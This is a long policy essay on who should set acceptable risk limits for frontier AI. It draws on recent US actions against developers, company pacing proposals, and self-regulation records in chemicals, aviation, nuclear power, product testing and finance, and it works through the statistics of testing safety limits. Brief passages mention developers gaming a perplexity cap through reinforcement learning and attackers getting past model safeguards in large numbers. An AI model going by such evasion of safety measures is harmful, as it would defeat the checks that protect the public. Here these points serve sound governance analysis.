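In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

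These events show that developers do not have the final say. For 19 days, Anthropic could not offer models that it had judged safe enough to release. But the government did not replace the company's limit with a public one. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Other developers could not tell from the episode how much risk would lead to an order like the one Anthropic received, and people exposed to the risk could not tell whether the models had become safer by July or officials had become more tolerant of risk.

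Some cooperation has also been less coercive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators inside a company can help a government learn what the company's models do, which it must know before it can set any sensible limit.

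China has set a numerical limit on how often public chatbots may break its content rules. Under technical requirements issued in 2024 by a national standards committee, TC260, providers must test these chatbots on at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must be free of listed problems, which range from discrimination to threats to state security. American law leaves such limits almost entirely to companies. For catastrophic risks, China relies on much less specific guidance. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, recommends grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The framework is not binding and does not state an acceptable probability of disaster.

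### What the companies now ask for

Leading developers no longer defend purely voluntary limits. Anthropic states in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers do not gravitate to the weakest. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, is conceding the argument of Raman and colleagues unusually directly. It would also benefit, since rules that bind everyone would protect it from less careful rivals.

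Amodei argued in June 2026 that the measures safety advocates had mostly pursued, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were not enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the president's order to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole.

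Amodei also offers the strongest defence of what companies can do without legislation. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them attracted by its safety practices, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become more interested in adopting the same practice. If so, competition for staff can raise standards even while competition for customers lowers them. The effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. Competition for staff did not allow Anthropic to keep its promise to pause regardless of what others did.

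OpenAI published a blueprint for national rules in 2026 and called in September for them to be mandatory. The blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models, and prepare the country's defences against biological and cyber threats. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critic argues that the blueprint's obligations would have to be introduced in sequence because they depend on prerequisites it does not state. The most important requirements, such as evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports from different companies, could not start on the day a law passed. For example, a government that ordered developers to prove that their risks were acceptable would first have to settle what counts as proof.

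On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. As The Next Web reported, they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

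Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to 1 in 4, its perplexity would fall to 4. Perplexity is attractive because developers could compute the same measure for very different models without first agreeing on a list of dangerous abilities.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects the measure to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model far better at planning an attack but no better at predicting text, and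 so stay within the limit.

Perplexity also shares the main weakness of capability thresholds. A model with a given score could be safe behind strong safeguards and dangerous if anyone could download it. Altman and Brockman would require adequate safeguards at each step, but someone would still have to decide what is adequate. An agreement that every developer joined could end the race between them, but they would still be deciding how much risk to impose on people who had no part in the agreement.

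## What self-regulation has achieved in other industries

Raman and colleagues cite no evidence that self-regulation has proved inadequate, but other industries have tried it for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. It is easier to judge this record fairly if we separate choosing how much risk the public should bear from keeping the risk below that limit.

### Responsible Care, a code without a limit

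American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and by 1990, 58% of the public had an unfavourable view of the industry, according to polls. The main trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices and to assess their own progress every year.

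None of these practices capped pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm choose its own target, which it could in principle meet by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The code did not require anyone outside the industry to check compliance, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

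King and Lenox tested Responsible Care on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade they studied, so the programme would have looked successful without a comparison between members and non-members.

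The comparison could still be misleading, because the firms that joined were larger, better known and more polluting for their size than the rest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Some of these factors came from the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining the programme costs the company less, but that pressure doesn't make its factory in Louisiana any cleaner.

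On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase only in some versions of the analysis and no general reduction in any, so the lack of benefit is better established than the harm.

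The programme may have done more for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.6 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 for non-members. But after correcting for the kinds of firm that joined, the researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

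That figure is probably too high. The model implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.7 accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes. This is impossible, because the first count should include the second. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

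Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what each costs the firm. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and closer attention from managers can often make one less likely. Cutting toxic releases requires expensive equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a firm gained little by emitting less. This fits Shavell's model, in which firms take care to avoid the harms they expect to pay for.

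As a remedy, the association made outside audits compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from a government or campaigners. Checks alone may achieve little when the code they enforce sets no limit on pollution.

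### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Public limits already existed in aviation, but Boeing's judgment determined which of them applied. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, including its new flight control software, MCAS.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, and MCAS pushed it down again by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. One faulty sensor could make MCAS do this when the nose wasn't too high. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

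Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. This meant that a failure might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the pilots' workload, but would not destroy it. Current FAA guidance allows major failures about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as catastrophic failures, which are limited to one in a billion. A "catastrophic" rating should also have ruled out a system that one bad sensor could set off, because FAA rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

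Boeing based its rating partly on simulator tests. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would correct the problem immediately. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

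The FAA was not equipped to correct the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the United States and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

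Self-regulation alone does not explain the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) faults Boeing's assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider this unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department wanted to keep the system and protect the employees doing the delegated work from pressure, Claims Journal (2020) reported. The more specific danger is that a regulator that lets a company classify its own hazards can end up letting it choose the limit on risk too. AI developers make a similar classification when they decide whether a model has reached a capability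 threshold.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade every plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The grades affect what operators pay for insurance.

King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and named several conditions that the chemical industry lacked. INPO involved only a few companies, and they hardly competed because government regulated the electricity market. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. This gave each company a reason to press the others to improve.

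INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the commission a critical assessment it had made of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

The commission, not INPO, decided how much risk the public should bear when it set the American limits for core damage and large releases of radioactivity. INPO holds operators to standards of management and training that go beyond the legal minimum. But it could not have authorised the industry to expose its neighbours to ten times the risk, even if the industry had wanted to.

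INPO's effect on safety is also harder to measure than its reputation suggests. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident that seriously damaged a core. If each reactor had only just met the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of such a record would be:

e^(−4,500 / 10,000) = 64%

A clean record was therefore likely even without INPO, provided the operators met the regulator's limit. If the true risk had been ten times higher, the chance of a clean record would have been about 1%, so the record counts against the idea that the industry was careless. But the commission also tightened its rules after 1979. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

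### Product testing by Underwriters Laboratories

A private body can also choose the limit itself. William Henry Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers worried about the new electrical equipment. UL writes standards for products such as heaters and cables, including limits on how hot their parts can get. It tests samples and lets makers put its mark on products that pass. Many retailers insist on the mark or an equivalent, and local electrical codes often require certified equipment.

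Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best evidence that a private body can set a good safety limit. It is much weaker evidence for letting manufacturers set their own limits, because it was created to check them. Insurers funded UL and also paid fire claims, so a loose standard would have cost them money. Today UL earns most of its income from the companies whose products it tests. This gives it a reason to be lenient, but its mark would be worth little if buyers stopped trusting it.

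UL can also learn from small accidents. When battery-powered hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, UL produced a safety standard for them within months. In February 2016 the US consumer safety agency warned makers and sellers to meet it, which gave the private standard much of the force of a regulation. UL could learn from the fires because they were frequent and easy to trace, and few did serious damage. Standards for AI models that could help cause a pandemic can't be developed this way, because a single pandemic would do too much harm.

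### Medical devices and the manufacturer's own criteria

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer both decides how much risk is acceptable and keeps its devices within that limit. Its senior management must adopt a policy for making that decision, taking account of the law, the current state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The standard does not specify an acceptable probability of injury or death. Suppose one maker of insulin pumps accepts one dangerous overdose in every 10,000 years of patient use, and another accepts one in every 100,000; both could comply with the standard.

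The law then limits the manufacturer's choice. European rules require companies to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For most riskier devices, an outside body or a government agency examines the company's case before the device goes on sale. In 2012, the European edition of ISO 14971 added annexes listing ways in which the standard was looser than EU law. The standard let manufacturers disregard negligible risks and consider costs when deciding how far to reduce the others, whereas the law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible.

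The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides the work in a similar way, since each developer proposes and justifies its own criteria. But officials reviewing a developer's limit for biological weapons risk have almost nothing to compare it with, unlike those reviewing a new insulin pump, who can compare it with decades of older pumps and with the disease it treats.

### Industry rules with a government veto

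American stockbrokers write many of their own rules, but under government supervision. Every brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body with a budget of $1.3 billion. Thomas, who wants a similar organisation for AI, explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's major rules after public comment and can reverse minor ones within 60 days. FINRA can fine its members or ban them for life, and members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

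The industry therefore drafts the limit, and the government can reject or change it. This arrangement has had serious failures. In 1994, economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring FINRA's predecessor, which supervised the market, to include seats for the public on its governing board. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after missing Bernie Madoff's fraud.

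The electricity grid shows more clearly what government backing adds, because the same industry body has worked both with and without it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standards were voluntary when a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Canada in 2003. Investigators found that companies had violated several of them, and Congress then made such standards mandatory. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the industry body still writes and enforces the standards, while a federal commission approves them and can request new ones. The power to request new standards matters because an industry body can also keep a limit loose by never proposing a stricter one.

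### The trouble with learning from famous cases

These industries are not a random sample. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that they arose in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. A simple comparison with other industries would therefore make such codes look ineffective even if they worked.

Disasters also distort the record because they draw attention to the companies that had them. Suppose 100 companies certify parts of their own products, and each has a 5% chance of a major accident over ten years. About five will become notorious, and people who have heard only of those five will conclude that self-certification always fails. The other 95 might be just as careless, but few people will investigate them. INPO, by contrast, is famous because it followed a well-known disaster that did not happen again.

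The studies of Responsible Care deserve more weight than either kind of story because they include ordinary firms and compare members with non-members. But they cover only one programme in one country and depended on unusually good public data. King and Lenox warn that outsiders could not repeat their work in many industries. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it for AI because no comparable register records how often each developer's models cause harm.

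### Which conditions the AI industry meets

In April 2026, Thomas proposed that Congress require every large AI developer to join a supervised body modelled on FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American developer except xAI, would write the rules, and a new federal agency would have the final say. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further safety tests before release. If the developer skipped those tests, the Forum could fine it and suspend the model.

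The proposal would remove several weaknesses of the developers' current frameworks. Careful companies would no longer lose business to careless members, and competition law would not stop companies from agreeing on standards. The Forum could hire experts at market salaries and update a test far faster than Congress could amend a statute. The proposal also meets some of Rees's conditions, as the table shows.

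| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes, several dozen | No, about 1,500 | Yes, perhaps a dozen |
| Shared fate | Strong | Moderate, as after Bhopal | Probably strong after a disaster, weak before one |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No |
| Peer pressure | Strong, with grades for every plant | Weak | Weak, mostly through competition for staff |
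| A regulator that can step in | Yes | Partly, since many releases were unregulated | Partly, in the EU and the US |
| Reliable measures of safety | Yes, for daily operations | Yes, for toxic releases | Few |

Competition is the largest difference. A nuclear operator in the 1980s could share a safety improvement with another company without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Compulsory membership would help with rules that everyone can observe, such as a minimum testing period. It would help less with a developer's private judgment about whether a worrying test result is real, which is the kind of judgment Boeing got wrong.

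Thomas argues that a supervisor could watch a dozen developers far more closely than the SEC can watch over 3,000 brokers, but admits that each developer would have great political influence. Each would also have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. In response to worries about industry control, Thomas argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying and that a public procedure would be an improvement.

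*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that industry groups of this kind are not independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their money. It cites food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. FINRA is also funded by industry fees, so the source of funding alone does not settle whether a group is independent. It matters more whether the supervising agency understands the models well enough to reject a bad rule. An agency that had to approve complicated rules within months, using information from the companies that wrote them, could approve them without fully understanding them, as the FAA did with MCAS.

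Other advocates want the government to do much less. An opinion article in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, and that the industry should design its own regulatory body, which Congress would grant powers. It recommends self-regulation to technology executives as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". An industry that adopts rules mainly to avoid stricter ones has a reason to make them just strict enough to satisfy Congress, and those rules may be much looser than the people exposed to the risk would choose.

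Thomas's proposal would be stronger if the agency decided, after public consultation, how much the yearly chance of a catastrophe may rise, and the Forum worked out which tests and safeguards keep models below that limit. The nuclear industry divides the work in roughly this way. Under the current proposal, the Forum would draft both the limit and the tests, and the agency would review a number the developers had already chosen.

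## How regulators can set a tolerance, and what can go wrong

A regulator that wants to choose the limit itself must do so before anyone tests the model. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first announce the failure rate it will accept, after which the developer must show that its system stays below that rate. They compare this to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will die even if every driver obeys it. Engineers can estimate how many will die at each speed, but the estimate alone does not determine what the limit should be.

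### From a public limit to a checked safety case

Raman and colleagues likewise want a public body to set the limit and the developer to make a safety case, which government institutes or sector regulators would check.

The public body first has to define the harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that this includes deciding where the harm must occur, how soon, and how directly the model must cause it. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but harm from an AI model could occur anywhere. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but miss a biological weapon that took three years to build. A limit on direct effects would cover deaths in an attack planned with the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

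Setting a tolerance also requires deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, originally defined a catastrophic financial loss as at least $10 billion. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the minimum to $100 billion, partly because estimates of current damage already exceeded $10 billion. That change is sensible for a study that ranks risks, but a regulator that raised its threshold for the same reason would tolerate more harm whenever the damage grew.

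The public body then sets the limit. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and want regulators to explain how developers should weigh benefits against risks below that level. Koessler and colleagues would let larger benefits justify a looser limit. Suppose that, after consultation, the public body decides that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Because estimates of this risk could easily be wrong, it also requires a tenfold margin, so the developer must show an estimate below 1 in a million.

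The EU's Code of Practice already asks for such a margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. They find that developers often leave it out.

In its safety case, the developer might argue that there will be five serious attempts at such an attack worldwide each year, and that the model without safeguards would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 1 in 200 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. To reduce that added risk to 1 in a million, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 5,000 of the attackers from getting the model's help. The developer would need evidence for each of these numbers, and the number of attempts would probably have to come from a government's intelligence services.

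Assessors must also be independent. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many assessments companies describe as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Reformers have proposed that regulators keep a list of assessors and rotate them, that developers pay into a common fund, and that assessors have a legal right to publish critical findings. Assessors also need more access than ordinary users have, because tests that look only at a model's answers tend to miss risks.

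### How much testing a strict limit requires

A developer can show by testing alone that failures are fairly rare, but not that they are extremely rare. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

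To show that no more than 1 in 5,000 attackers get past the safeguards, the developer in the example would therefore need 15,000 independent simulated attacks without a success. If one attack succeeded, the developer would need about 23,700 in total. A limit of one in a billion would require 3 billion trials without a failure. In aviation, where the limit is per flight hour, a thousand aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340 years to accumulate that many hours.

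Aircraft makers avoid this by combining tests with analysis. If three systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, and a catastrophe requires all three to fail in the same hour, the chance of a catastrophe in any given hour is one in a billion. About 3,000 hours of testing could support the failure rate for each system. But three filters that a developer trained on the same examples would not fail independently, and might all miss the same attack.

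The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when an attacker chooses what to type. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter misses 1 in 5,000 requests at random, someone who sends 1,000 different requests has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. The developer must therefore test whole attack campaigns, which takes far longer than testing single requests.

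Levy and Perl propose a method that needs fewer trials because it measures how close a system comes to failing. Testers make many slightly altered copies of an image, for example with added glare, and record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to these scores, calculate how often the system would choose the wrong answer, and average the result over many images. In one test on a language model, the method estimated that the model would handle 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, and an exact count gave 94.61%.

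That is accurate enough for a limit of 1 in 100. But the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as the one-in-a-billion limit in Levy and Perl's example, an automatic emergency braking system. They would allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is very conservative. Keeping that error below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion samples by this method. They do not report measurements for the braking system, so their example illustrates the procedure but does not show that a developer could meet the limit.

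They also acknowledge that their certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, unfair treatment or conditions outside the range tested, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. The bell curve often fits text poorly. The proposal therefore suits a braking system better than a frontier model, though the idea of publicly fixing the limit before the test applies to both.

When failures would cause only minor harm, a regulator can learn more after release. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would complete 3 billion in 300 days, and the developer could start with few users and expand as the evidence improved. A regulator cannot rely on this approach when a failure could cause a pandemic, because even one would be far too many.

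### What experts think

Experts broadly reject leaving the decision to companies, but most do not want to give it to governments alone either. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 did. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 126 to 128 answered each question about who should set thresholds.

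| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or companies (0.79) for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold.

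The researchers warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it did not ask whether they are. About 61% of participants lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the results are weak evidence of what experts in poorer countries would want. The survey also did not settle how a panel's members should vote or who should choose them.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) offers weaker support than Raman and colleagues suggest. Of the 303 experts invited to judge 27 safety measures, 76 replied, and only 7.9% of those were from industry. One measure was for a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, to set limits that would force a company to halt development or deployment. Depending on the type of risk, 51–78% agreed that this would effectively reduce the risk, and 97% considered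 it technically feasible. The experts were not asked who should set the limits.

The researchers also told participants to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would implement it well, and that the regulator would be competent. The results therefore cannot show that regulators are competent. Even under these assumptions, several experts doubted that companies would stop when they crossed a limit, given the competition they face.

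Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a discussion of thresholds at the AI summit in Paris with nuclear power and aviation specialists, AI developers, researchers and the EU's AI Office. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, on the OECD's AI website, reports that some participants thought AI was too new, too changeable and too general in its uses for limits like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair reason to start early, but nuclear engineers could at least study pumps and valves that other industries had used for decades.

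### Asking the public

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted input from academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) much more than from the general public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. People need that knowledge to estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but regulators can still ask those without it how much risk they would accept in return for better medicines.

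Regulators usually publish a draft limit and invite comments, as American nuclear regulators did before adopting their safety goals. Anyone can respond, but few do. The public consultation that accompanied the expert survey had 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. A company with a policy department can easily submit a detailed response, while a nurse who will work with the model may never hear about the consultation.

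A representative survey reaches people who would not volunteer, but it has to ask simple questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, whether it needs regulation, and whether their country should work with other countries on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. A government could use the answers to judge whether voters would support a regulator or a treaty, but not to decide whether its limit should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

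A citizens' panel gives a smaller group time to hear evidence and argue. NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, set up a council of 30 members of the public in 2002 to advise it on moral questions. When most members wanted special treatment for patients in immediate danger of death, NICE considered the advice but did not adopt it as a general rule. Such a panel can improve a decision, but its advice is not binding unless the law makes it so.

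A panel on AI could decide how to compare one large disaster with many small accidents, and the regulator could turn its answer into a limit. If the panel judged that an accident killing 1,000 people is as bad as 3,000 separate deaths, the exponent in the formula for societal risk would be:

a = log 3,000 / log 1,000 = 1.16

Under the Dutch exponent of 2, the same accident is as bad as a million separate deaths. Probably few panel members would choose that figure if someone explained it to them, though they might still want a strict limit for other reasons.

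Developers could use any of these methods, but few seem to. Stelling and colleagues gave one company a score of zero on this point because they found no sign that it had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. They also gave it no credit for explaining why its tolerance differed from those of other industries. A regulator should have to give that explanation too. Otherwise, it could copy aviation's limit without anyone noticing that it had ignored the differences between the industries.

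### Objections to letting regulators decide

Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. They need less technical knowledge to choose a limit than to enforce it, just as a parliament can set a drink-driving limit without knowing how to build a breathalyser. But a regulator that cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one will accept the company's judgment, as the FAA did with Boeing. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own risk estimates, because companies have an incentive to submit low ones. This requires skilled staff, computing power and a right to inspect models. Ziosi and colleagues find that only a few well-resourced organisations can evaluate models rigorously, so most countries would have to share assessors or borrow them.

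The estimates may be too unreliable to support a strict rule. If the limit is 1 in a million, one team of assessors might put a model's risk at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates improve. Crossing a threshold could require a company to run more tests or notify a regulator that can veto the release. Experts in the survey agreed strongly that crossing a risk threshold should lead to closer scrutiny (1.49), but were evenly balanced on whether to avoid an automatic ban (0.00).

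This flexibility is risky because a company that treats the threshold as one consideration among many can always find another that favours release. A regulator could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what happens when the threshold is exceeded. For example, if any credible estimate exceeded the limit, officials could still use their judgment to allow the release, but only after publishing their reasons.

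A better-written safety case would not remove the uncertainty either. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of. They warn that a safety case could create a false sense of safety about rare but severe failures.

Industry may also come to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal outcome, because companies care intensely about the rules while most voters hardly notice them. Officials who hope to work in the industry later may also be lenient with it. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues worried that compulsory risk assessments would favour large companies with big compliance budgets. A leading developer might therefore welcome strict rules that kept out smaller rivals.

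Governments can make it harder for an industry to control its regulator. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. A new AI regulator could avoid that conflict from the start. A numerical limit on risk would also help, because outsiders would notice if the regulator loosened it, but companies could then push for lower estimates of the risk instead. A regulator under industry control might be worse than no regulator if people trusted its approval.

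Critics of slow regulation have a strong case when a regulator prescribes particular tests, because if a test takes two years to agree on, developers may have replaced the models it was meant for. A limit on harm lasts longer, since people's views on how many deaths are acceptable do not change with each new model. Koessler and colleagues add that such a limit leaves companies free to find cheaper and better safeguards. The regulator could review the limit every few years and let technical staff update the tests every few months. The regulator would still need to act quickly when a model developed an unforeseen ability.

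Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they delayed. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, H the harm if it proves disastrous, and p the chance of disaster. Release is worthwhile on average if:

p < B / (B + H)

With a benefit of $10 billion and a possible harm of $1 trillion, the limit on the probability of harm is about 1%. An official who weighs the harm ten times as heavily, for fear of blame, would set it at about 0.1%. Patients who might have benefited from a new medicine would lose out because of this caution and might never know it. A regulator could publish an estimate of the benefits lost to each delay and work to a deadline. Some extra caution is still reasonable when a disaster would be irreversible, since a company can release a delayed model later.

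A government might also abuse the power to block a model by threatening a company that criticised it or favouring one that had donated to its campaign. The American government's use of export controls against Anthropic shows that officials can already stop a model without publishing a limit. A published limit, written reasons and a right of appeal would restrain them more than the present arrangement does. Levy and Perl's procedure would also help, because another assessor can repeat the test against the same published failure rate. But a government determined to abuse its power could misuse even a well-designed agency, so courts have to be able to overrule the agency's decisions.

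### One model under many jurisdictions

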